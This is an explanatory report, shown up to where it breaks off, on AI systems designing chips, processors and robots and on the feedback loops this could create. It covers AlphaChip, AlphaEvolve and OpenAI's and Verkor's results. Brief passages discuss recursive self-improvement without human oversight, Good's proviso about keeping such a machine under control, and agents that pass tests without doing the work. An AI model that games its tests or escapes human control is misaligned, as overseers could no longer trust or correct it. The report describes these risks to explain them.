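# AI that designs robots and AI hardware, and the feedback loops this could create

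## What the idea is and where it comes from

Designing a machine is intellectual work that includes deciding what the machine must do, comparing ways of doing it, calculating and checking. A computer program that does this work well can help design a better computer, which can run a better program. AI systems now do part of the design work on the chips that run AI, and similar methods produce robot bodies and the software that controls them. AI and hardware might keep improving each other this way, with each round going faster or further than the one before. Engineers call a process a feedback loop when its output becomes an input to its next round.

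### Good's argument

The best-known form of the idea comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that others often leave out when they quote him.

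Good had made the argument before, in a lecture at IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined that a good enough machine would be built for 100 million dollars and that its owners would then use it to design a better one. He expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore valued research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

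Good imagined his machine as a physical object, though many readers today take it for software. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking the neurons. He estimated that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He also thought that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment", and that it would be easier to teach if it were partly a robot.

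The argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that in computer hardware, as in farming and drug development, a steady rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Second, someone has to manufacture what the ultraintelligent machine designs, and manufacturing is not a purely intellectual activity. Good also forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, and it did not.

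In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated the hardware version of the feedback loop with a simple calculation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not grow exponentially for this to happen. Ord considers the model instructive but impractical. It leaves out the rising labour and capital that chip progress has needed, the physical limits of computing, and the time factories need to produce a new generation of chips.

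### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the Oxford research institute Forethought, divides the general idea into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to train AI systems, and the adjustments made to a model after its main training, while the computers stay the same. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months, though some adjustments take far less time. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because a developer can use an improved system for further research almost immediately.

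In the chip technology loop, AI systems improve the quality of chips. Forethought's central example is AI automating all research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories then produce chips that do more calculations per second, AI developers use those chips to train and run better models, and the better models help improve the next chips. The delays vary widely with the type of improvement. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but chipmakers must wait for ASML to build an improved machine and then fit it into a production line. Even when only the design changes, printing a new stock of chips takes many months.

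The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI systems and robots mine and transport materials, then build and operate chip factories. The additional chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. A new chip factory takes years to build, so this loop has the longest delay. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an early form that needs no robots. AI companies spend the money they earn with their chips on more chips, and people do the building. Once robots can do the building, they can also make solar panels and more robots, so the workforce grows with output.

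The software loop has received most of the attention. This report covers the chip technology and chip production loops, and the robots that the production loop depends on. These loops are slower, but they don't depend on the software loop succeeding. Forethought argues that hardware could continue an acceleration that software alone could not sustain, and roughly estimates that the slower loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop.

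### How a chip comes about

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU, used to train or run AI models. Much of its work is repeating one small operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. A circuit for that operation can illustrate the stages a chip goes through.

1. Specification (design). The team writes down what the chip must do, how fast, with how much electricity and at what price.
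2. Architecture (design). Architects decide how many multiply-and-add circuits the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how data will travel between the two.
3. RTL (design). Engineers describe the circuits in code, in a language such as Verilog or SystemVerilog. The abbreviation stands for register-transfer level: the code states what each circuit does in each clock cycle. Here it would state that, at every tick of the clock, the circuit multiplies its two inputs and adds the result to the stored total.
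4. Synthesis (design). Software translates the code into a network of logic gates, the elementary switches of a digital circuit. A multiplier for small numbers comes to some hundreds of gates.
5. Placement and routing (design). Software finds a position on the silicon for every gate and a path for every wire. Long wires slow the circuit down and waste power.
6. Verification (design). Engineers check that the circuit gives the right totals, that signals arrive in time and that the factory can manufacture the layout. Much of this runs alongside the earlier stages, because a mistake becomes more expensive the later anyone finds it.
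7. Tape-out (the end of design). The team sends the finished design to the factory.
8. Fabrication (physical work). The fab builds up the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer, over weeks or months. Workers and machines then cut, package and test the chips.
9. Installation (physical work). Technicians mount the chips in servers and connect the servers to power, cooling and a network in a data centre.

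The software for synthesis, layout and checking is called electronic design automation, or EDA. It includes, for example, the program that turns the multiplier's Verilog into a network of gates. Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area, or PPA, and improving one can worsen the others. A multiplier that finishes in one clock cycle instead of three may take up more silicon and draw more current. Before tape-out, engineers can also test the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure by loading a new file. A team might run a small neural network on the multiplier, find a fault and test the corrected code the same day. After tape-out, the same correction would require manufacturing a new version of the chip.

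Tape-out separates design from physical work fairly cleanly for a single chip, but the research that makes better chips possible is not so easily divided. Forethought classes the chip technology loop as virtual, but concedes that hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world and that much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside companies that are not AI developers. Both facts make this research harder to automate than writing RTL, which is text that a computer can check.

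### How a robot comes about

Robot development starts with the body, which means choosing the number and length of the limbs, the position of the joints, and the materials. Designers then choose actuators (the motors or other devices that produce movement) and sensors, such as cameras and gauges that measure joint angles. They also need a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators many times a second. An engineer can write the controller by hand or let it develop through trial and error. These choices depend on each other. A controller for four short legs will not work for two long ones, and heavier motors need a stronger frame, which adds more weight.

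Designers test the body and controller together in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where a thousand variants can fall over without damaging any hardware. Everything up to this point is design. Building a prototype and producing the robot are physical work, and production requires a supply of motors, gears, batteries and chips, as well as assembly lines.

Engineers usually have to revise a robot's design on the computer after they build a prototype. For example, a robot's foot may grip the ground in simulation but slip in reality because the simulation got the friction wrong. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Digital logic is easier to predict than friction, wear and impact, so a chip team can settle far more of its design before manufacturing than a robot team can. Robotics alternates between design and physical work, so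 even with software that speeds up design, engineers still have to wait for prototypes to be built and tested.

### Tools, partly closed loops and loops without people

A report that AI "designs chips" may describe a tool, a feedback loop that includes people, or one that runs without them, and these have very different consequences.

When people use AI as a tool, they set the problem, the program does one step, and they decide what to do with the result. Good expected people and machines to normally work this way, in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship, until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. He cited the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who remarked in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". A program that places gates on silicon is a tool in this sense. It makes the chip somewhat better, but if the chip goes into a washing machine, the improvement doesn't help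 AI, so there is no feedback loop.

In a partly closed loop, the result feeds back to the start, but people still do some of the work in each round. Such loops are older than modern AI. Better chips run better chip design tools, as Chan and colleagues note, and engineers have used those tools to design better chips. In their account, AI changes how much of the work passes from people to machines. That share matters because the tasks left to people, or to slow machinery, limit how fast the loop can run. Suppose that people do half of the work in each round, that the tasks follow one another, and that AI does its half instantly. The round then takes half as long as before and cannot get any shorter. If people do a tenth of the work, the round can become ten times as fast.

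AI software development is in this middle state. The AI developer Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI systems completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. These figures are self-reported. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) interprets Anthropic's account as a scale that runs from people writing all the code to AI agents training their own successors. It places current systems far along the scale in carrying out work, but much less far in choosing which problems matter.

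A loop without people lies at the end of that scale. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term recursive self-improvement only for this case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company added that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Ord uses the same term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that recursive self-improvement might already be under way. These statements are compatible because they concern different amounts of human involvement. In *Technological Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge argued that a machine at the far end of the scale, such as Good described, would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

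Whether people take part is also separate from whether progress speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts a software loop as self-sustaining when AI progress accelerates without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. A loop could run entirely without people and still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate for a time while people still made every important decision.

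Forethought counts the chip technology loop as automated once AI does all the research and design, even if human technicians still run every fab and install every server. Fully closing the hardware loop, so that it no longer needs people, would also require robots to take over the mining, construction and factory work.

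## How AI improves the circuits of existing chips

AI systems have improved commercial chips at two of the design stages described above. At the placement stage, a program learns where to put the parts of a circuit on the silicon. At the RTL stage, a language model rewrites a circuit's code so that it does the same job with less area, power or delay. People still choose the chip's purpose and overall architecture. Both stages suit AI because software can score an attempt without anyone manufacturing it.

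### Placement as a game

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a group of arithmetic circuits, and lay out each block separately. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. A list called the netlist records which parts are connected. Connected parts should be close together, but if too many parts are packed into one area, there is no room for the wires.

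Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe how engineers usually deal with this. They arrange the macros by hand, wait up to 72 hours for EDA software to evaluate the result, and revise it, often for months. The paper, which appeared in *Nature*, proposed reinforcement learning instead, a technique that trains a program (the agent) by letting it act and then giving it a score. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It works as follows:

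1. The agent receives the netlist, the size and type of each part, the positions of the macros it has already placed, and the macro to place next.
2. It chooses a position for that macro on a grid of up to 128 by 128 cells. The software rules out cells where something is in the way or where the layout would become too dense.
3. The agent repeats the first two steps until every macro has a position.
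4. A conventional algorithm positions the standard cells in clusters. It treats the wires roughly like springs that pull connected parts together.
5. The software scores the layout, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that moves that led to high scores become more likely.

The score, or reward, is

R = −(wirelength) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Wirelength estimates the total length of the wires, congestion measures how many wires need the same space, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the paper. All three terms lower the reward, so a better layout has a reward closer to zero. The terms are only estimates of how good a layout is, used because a full evaluation of the real aims, power, speed and area, takes far too long to run after every practice layout.

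The agent receives a reward only after its last move, so it can't tell directly which of a hundred moves spoiled a layout. To help, a second neural network estimates the final reward from an unfinished layout. There are too many possible layouts to try them all. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters can be placed on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 possibilities for the board game Go.

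### Learning from earlier chips

An agent trained in this way on one block would have to start again on the next. AlphaChip's main claim to novelty is that its agent applies what it learned on earlier blocks to new ones. The team first trained a neural network to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished placements. The network updates the numerical description of each connection using the descriptions of the two parts it joins, then updates each part's description using the average of its connections' descriptions. After repeated updates, the description of a memory also reflects the circuits around it. The agent uses the same network to process netlists it was not trained on.

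The team then trained the agent on up to 20 blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training. The pre-trained agent could place a new block in under a second, or produce a better layout after up to six hours of further training on that block. On Ariane, an open-source processor, it reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than an agent without pre-training.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, a leading academic placement program. In all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less than in the engineers' layout. The largest gains were in one block, where AlphaChip's layout needed about 16 per cent less area and 12 per cent less power than the engineers', although its signals missed their deadlines by more in total. The differences in the other blocks were small, and not all favoured AlphaChip.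 Its layouts used slightly more power than the engineers' in two blocks and had slightly longer wires in two.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in its successor, Trillium, as well as seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products. Because Google trains and runs its AI models on TPUs, this is a feedback loop, but only a partial one, since engineers still decide which layouts to use. Goldie and colleagues recall that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than human experts' layouts.

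### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods, in particular simulated annealing, which dates from 1983. An annealing program, which learns nothing from earlier chips, starts with any arrangement and repeatedly makes a random change, such as swapping two macros, keeping the change if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that make the score worse, so that it does not get stuck with a mediocre layout, but it does this less and less often as the run goes on.

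The dispute began inside Google, where a second team, including the chip design researcher Igor Markov, wrote a paper arguing that well-implemented annealing outperformed the *Nature* method. According to Goldie and colleagues, in February 2022 a Google review committee declined to publish the paper because its experiments did not support its conclusions.

A year later, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, published a replication. They reconstructed parts of the method that Google had released as programs without source code, and tested the method on other chip designs. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) then drew on both studies to argue that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also alleged that most of the inputs needed to reproduce the *Nature* paper's results had been withheld.

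In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. A commentary on the paper in the same journal was retracted by its author. A year later, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum in which Google's researchers described their method in more detail. Goldie and colleagues quote a message in which one of the journal's editors told them there was "little that actually needs correcting".

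Markov published his critique again in November 2024, and Google replied with *That Chip Has Sailed*. The paper's main objection is that Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that had never seen a game. They also object that the replication used too little computing power, stopped training too early and relied on outdated manufacturing processes. They describe an unpublished blind test from May 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often, followed by those of human experts and then those of two commercial programs.

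Both sides had interests at stake, so the experiments are more useful than the accusations. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention, AlphaChip. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose his part in one of the studies he reviewed. Cheng and Kahng had helped to develop RePlAce, which Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat.

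Cheng and colleagues answered the technical objections by rerunning the experiments. The expanded version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review in December 2025. The table compares its set-up with the earlier ones. The sizes in nanometres are names of manufacturing processes, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.

| | *Nature* paper, 2021 | First replication, 2023 | Updated replication, 2025 |
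|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model; also the team's own |
| Parallel programs generating practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing processes | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team also doubled the amount of training. It kept to eight GPUs because Google researchers had recommended such a set-up in a later paper. On the one TPU-era test case Google had made public, the team's AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's reference run, which suggests the team was using the software correctly.

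The new tests covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the best score in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. The team then completed every layout with commercial software and measured the results. Annealing gave shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip did better on total missed deadlines in most of them. For the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires of all in eight of the nine cases.

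The difference in computing time was much larger. For one four-core processor, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, if one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors. Annealing used about 900, and the Cadence program used fewer than three. Cheng and colleagues also found that when AlphaChip was run twice with identical settings on the same machine, one run could produce a usable layout and the other none.

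They also found that the reward that AlphaChip and annealing try to improve only weakly predicts the quality of the finished circuit. Its rank correlation was about 0.3 with power and 0.1 with total missed deadlines, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Goldie and colleagues reply that indirect targets are often imperfect, and that language models also learn from a noisy task, predicting the next word. That is a fair defence of indirect targets in general, but with correlations this weak, a better reward for either method is little evidence that its chip is better.

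The two sides have still not tested the methods on the same modern commercial designs. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025. Google's best evidence comes from TPU blocks that outsiders cannot examine, and its software licences forbid it from publishing comparisons with commercial tools. The public evidence shows that AlphaChip produces layouts good enough for Google to manufacture, but not that it beats the best alternatives. If a conventional program can place a block about as well in twenty minutes, learned placement does little to speed up a hardware feedback loop.

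### Rewriting circuit code

Placement rearranges a circuit's parts, whereas rewriting its RTL can remove some of them. A language model can do this in a cycle of five steps:

1. Propose. The model reads the code for a block and writes a different version.
2. Prove equivalence. A checking program compares the two versions and rejects the new one if its behaviour differs.
3. Synthesise. EDA software turns the new code into logic gates.
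4. Measure. The software reports the area, estimates the power and calculates how quickly signals pass through.
5. Repeat. The model receives the results and proposes another change.

Suppose a circuit has to output a × b when a control signal is on and c × d when it is off. A straightforward version computes both products with two multipliers and then selects one, so one multiplier's work is always wasted. A better version selects the inputs first, either a and b or c and d, and sends them to a single multiplier. This produces the same outputs and saves several hundred gates, even when the numbers are small. But the control signal now has to arrive before the multiplication starts. If it tends to arrive late, the smaller circuit may be slower, which is why the cycle measures speed as well as area.

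The equivalence check makes it safe to use a language model, which can write code that looks right but fails for rare inputs. Testing every input is rarely possible. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. The checking program instead treats both circuits as logical formulas and searches for an input that would make their outputs differ. It either finds one or proves that none exists. If the new circuit delivers its answer a clock cycle earlier, the checker and the circuits that receive the answer must both allow for the shift.

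The original code specifies exactly what the new version must do. A circuit designed from a written description is harder to check, because the description may be ambiguous or incomplete. But an equivalence check cannot reveal a mistake that was already in the original code.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, automates this kind of search for many types of code. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve stores the best versions and includes some of them in later prompts so the models can build on them.

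Google applied AlphaEvolve to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve found a change to the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. The gain was modest. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the synthesis software had independently found the same saving later in the design process.

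AlphaEvolve's larger reported gains came from software running on existing hardware. It achieved a 23 per cent speedup in a kernel (a small program that performs a basic operation on the chip) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. These improvements get more useful work from each chip without changing its circuits, so they belong to the software loop rather than to chip technology.

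### OpenAI's results on Jalapeño and AMD circuits

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed claims about rewriting circuits. The claims concern circuits in Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, and in processors by AMD, one of the main makers of GPUs. Jalapeño is built to run AI models rather than train them. It went from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*.

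Engineers began using o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to help design the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) explains that much of the work went through XLS, an open-source tool that lets engineers describe circuits in a language closer to ordinary programming languages and converts the description into Verilog. This suited language models, which are trained on far more ordinary code than circuit code. By the end of the project, newer models could work on Verilog directly.

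Most of the savings came from arithmetic circuits. In Jalapeño's matrix unit, which multiplies large tables of numbers, one redesigned multiplier used about 15 per cent less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also saved about 15 per cent but still took two cycles. In the vector unit, which performs calculations on lists of numbers, the models found circuits that could share hardware and places where the chip stored intermediate results unnecessarily. They also tried different ways of dividing a calculation between clock cycles.

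OpenAI's team estimates that the models' proposals together reduced standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit. According to Infobae, OpenAI described the 10 per cent at the Hot Chips conference in 2026 as a saving compared with a design that people had optimised. The company has since manufactured the chip and says that the changes work in silicon. The Jalapeño results are therefore better supported than a figure from synthesis alone, but a working chip confirms only that the new circuits work. The size of the saving still rests on OpenAI's comparison with a version that it did not build.

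The AMD results are more striking because the starting point was a mature commercial product. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 per cent in power, performance and area (PPA) for circuits in AMD's flagship GPU, compared with versions that were already heavily optimised. Its model rewrote the SystemVerilog code and used Synopsys tools to check that each circuit behaved as before and to measure the effect. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent to a factory and is keeping others for future chips. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

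The 14 per cent is the best result, not the average. It also combines or selects from three different quantities, so it does not mean that a GPU will calculate 14 per cent faster, as Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out. A circuit that uses 14 per cent less power at the same speed does no additional calculations unless the designers use the saved power elsewhere. There are no published measurements from finished AMD chips, so the figures rely on design software, whose estimates of power and timing can differ from what engineers measure on silicon.

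OpenAI describes the AMD work as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would make this kind of optimisation about two and a half times as fast as before. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* treats the figure as a claim by the company. It is hard to treat it as more than that, because measuring the speedup would require a second team to work on the same circuits without the models. The same applies to an earlier statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about area savings in the company's own chip. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* quotes him as saying that human experts agreed the improvements were possible but would have needed about a month to find them.

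If the estimates are roughly right, the models' main contribution was speed. They found improvements that good engineers could also have found with enough time. This could still matter a great deal, because chip teams work to deadlines and leave many circuits not fully optimised when nobody has a month to spend on each. A model can work through hundreds of circuits, and the equivalence check limits the harm from its mistakes. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the company had not replaced its engineers and that their guidance remained essential.

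### From a block to a whole chip

OpenAI's percentages apply to parts of a chip, and the effect on the whole depends on how large those parts are. Suppose that the vector unit fills 30 per cent of a die, the piece of silicon that holds one chip. A 13 per cent saving in that unit then saves

0.13 × 0.30 = 0.039

or about 4 per cent of the die. The 30 per cent is an invented figure, because OpenAI's percentages do not come with the size of each unit.

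Even 4 per cent may be too high. OpenAI measured standard-cell area, which leaves out large memories. If memories took up a third of the vector unit and stayed the same size, the saving would apply to only 20 per cent of the die and come to 2.6 per cent. Designers may also be unable to use the freed space if it is scattered in small gaps between other circuits.

The same arithmetic limits future gains. If AI halved the area of a unit that filled 30 per cent of the die, the chip would shrink by 15 per cent, and even removing the unit entirely would save only 30 per cent. Larger improvements require changes to more of the chip, including its memory and how data travels between units. Architects decide these things before anyone writes the RTL.

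Speeding up one part of AI training can have a much smaller effect on the total training time. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. That saving is worthwhile for a company that spends very large sums on training, but it makes the next round of AI development only slightly faster.

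## How AI designs whole chips and shortens the design cycle

An AI system that designs a whole processor, rather than improving one circuit, has to choose an architecture, write all the RTL, find its own mistakes and produce a layout. Several systems did this in 2026, mostly for small processors that nobody has manufactured. These systems are agents, in which a language model runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for days.

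Agents of this kind could save much more time than a tool that does a single step. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over 400 million dollars and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Even if a program wrote the RTL instantly, the team would still need many months for testing and layout.

### From a written specification to a layout

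Krishna and his co-authors work for Verkor, a startup that develops design agents. Their agent, Design Conductor, spent 12 hours turning a 219-word document into the layout of a processor called VerCore. The document asked for a 32-bit core that runs RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out. It also asked for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and a pipeline with five stages. A pipeline works like an assembly line, so that while one circuit calculates the result of an instruction, another already fetches the next. The agent worked as follows:

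1. Planning. The agent wrote a proposal that described each pipeline stage and what would happen when an instruction needed a result that was not ready. It checked the proposal by tracing sample instructions through it, one clock cycle at a time.
2. RTL and test benches. The agent wrote the code for each module, along with a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to the module and checks the outputs. It moved on only when the module passed.
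3. Integration. It connected the modules, ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of Spike, an established RISC-V simulator.
4. Debugging. Whenever the two disagreed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause, corrected the code and ran the test again.
5. Layout. Open-source EDA software turned the RTL into gates, placed them and routed the wires. When the timing reports showed that signals arrived too late, the agent went back and changed the RTL.

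In one debugging round, the processor wrote a number to the wrong place. The program had jumped to a later instruction, but the processor had already fetched the instruction right after the jump, and it carried that instruction out instead of discarding it. The agent converted the signals into a table, traced the unwanted instruction through the pipeline and found that the circuit for discarding it did not work.

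VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, somewhat below the target, and its benchmark score roughly matches that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. These figures come from design software. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* points out that no factory has made the processor and that its layout relies on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process.

Programs have been able to design simple processors for a few years. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that generated a RISC-V processor in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. It performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. Newer agents can start from a description in ordinary language, and they have become cheap to run. Hsu (2026) used a consumer AI subscription to turn a text description of a similar core into a 1.55 GHz layout. Four runs used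 $9.80 worth of model output and took just over two and a half hours.

An AI accelerator needs two things that VerCore did not. The first is a performance model, a simplified program that estimates how fast a proposed chip would run real workloads. Architects build it before anyone writes RTL, so that they can compare options such as more memory or more multipliers in minutes. The second is software for the finished chip, including firmware, which starts and controls it, and kernels, which run its main calculations. Kernels greatly affect the chip's speed. When OpenAI received its first Jalapeño chips in May 2026, an important calculation initially ran at 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum. According to Infobae, OpenAI's models raised this to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours.

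Some systems divide these jobs among several agents. *A3D* (2026) gives each step of accelerator design to a specialist agent and uses conventional software for work that must be exact, because language models sometimes invent facts and lose track of long tasks.

### Why verification takes so much of the work

Krishna and colleagues note that estimates often put verification at more than half of a chip's total development cost. A mistake found after tape-out is very expensive. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, costs over 30 million dollars for a 2-nanometre process.

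A new design also has no earlier version to compare against, so engineers must decide what counts as correct and then test as many situations as they can. Verkor's second agent generated 918,000 test cases for a single unit that adds and subtracts numbers.

Simulation is slow, too. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a processor on a standard set of programs with about 30 trillion instructions. A software simulation of RTL runs thousands of instructions a second, so the full set would take about 95 years at 10,000 a second. An FPGA runs millions a second and would take 35 days at 10 million. The Berkeley team therefore used short samples for everyday testing and FPGAs for the final check.

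Verkor's second agent ran into the same limit. In 80 hours it designed VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses the data a language model keeps about the text it is processing and calculates with it. The agent replaced its circuit for exponentials after finding it too inaccurate in some situations. It also had to trace many small differences from the reference software, most of which were harmless rounding. But Verkor had too few simulation servers to test the whole system on more than 64 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so a fault that appeared only in long documents could have gone unnoticed.

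Agents may also find a way to pass a test without doing the work. Cui and colleagues ran their agents in a closed environment where the agents could neither see nor change the programs that scored them. If an agent writes both a circuit and its only test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, which makes an outside reference such as Spike very valuable.

### What people still decide

People decide what to build and which trade-offs to accept. Verkor's engineers chose VerTQ's compression method, number formats, clock rate and the FPGA it should fit. They also told the agent to leave out all error handling. That omission may be sensible for a demonstration but dangerous in a car, and the agent could not know how the chip would be used unless someone told it.

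Late in 2025, people also had to make sure the parts of a design worked together. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes an agent that wrote good modules but could not reliably combine them into a complex system. It compares the agent to a fast, cheap junior engineer. Krishna and colleagues similarly report that their first agent needed a very precise specification. They say newer models and a redesigned system made their second agent much better at architecture, though this is Verkor's judgement of its own product.

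In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, coding and testing. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports even less human involvement. One person, working evenings and weekends, directed agents that took a small neural network from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks, with formal proofs for parts of the system. The design went to a shared manufacturing run, where many customers split the cost of making small chips.

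Some of the human work has moved from designing the chip to designing the process that designs it. Cui and colleagues' system, MiracleGro, improves BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed for more than a decade. Agents study parts of the processor, propose changes, write the RTL and combine the best results. In less than a month, without human help, the final version of MiracleGro made BOOM 2.34 times as fast. The gain has two factors:

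1.85 (instructions per clock cycle) × 1.27 (clock rate) ≈ 2.35

The small difference comes from rounding. The new design takes up 33 per cent more area.

Building MiracleGro took people many months. The first version always worked on the processor's worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed from round to round, so it neglected the rest of the processor. The team then made the agents take turns on 11 parts of the processor. When the number of instructions per cycle stopped rising, people changed the goal to total running time. The team expects that other hardware projects can reuse the system, which would spread this effort over many designs.

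The factor of 2.34 is much larger than the single-digit and low double-digit percentage gains on AMD's circuits, but BOOM had more room for improvement. Its small academic team had never been able to build in all the techniques that commercial processors use. The clock rate is also an estimate for an old 130-nanometre process, and nobody has manufactured the new version.

### OpenAI's tests on two small processors

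In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of five of its models on two open-source RISC-V cores: PicoRV32, a compact core for FPGAs, and Ibex, which controls the OpenTitan security chip. In one task, a model received a core's existing code and had to increase the core's throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second. In the other, the model received a written specification and a code template, and designed a core from scratch.

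IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, a Chinese report on the tests, explains the scoring. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the other designs, OpenAI measured how many instructions each completed per clock cycle on programs the model had not seen, and multiplied this by the highest clock rate that Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, estimated for it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best designs scored 1.0.

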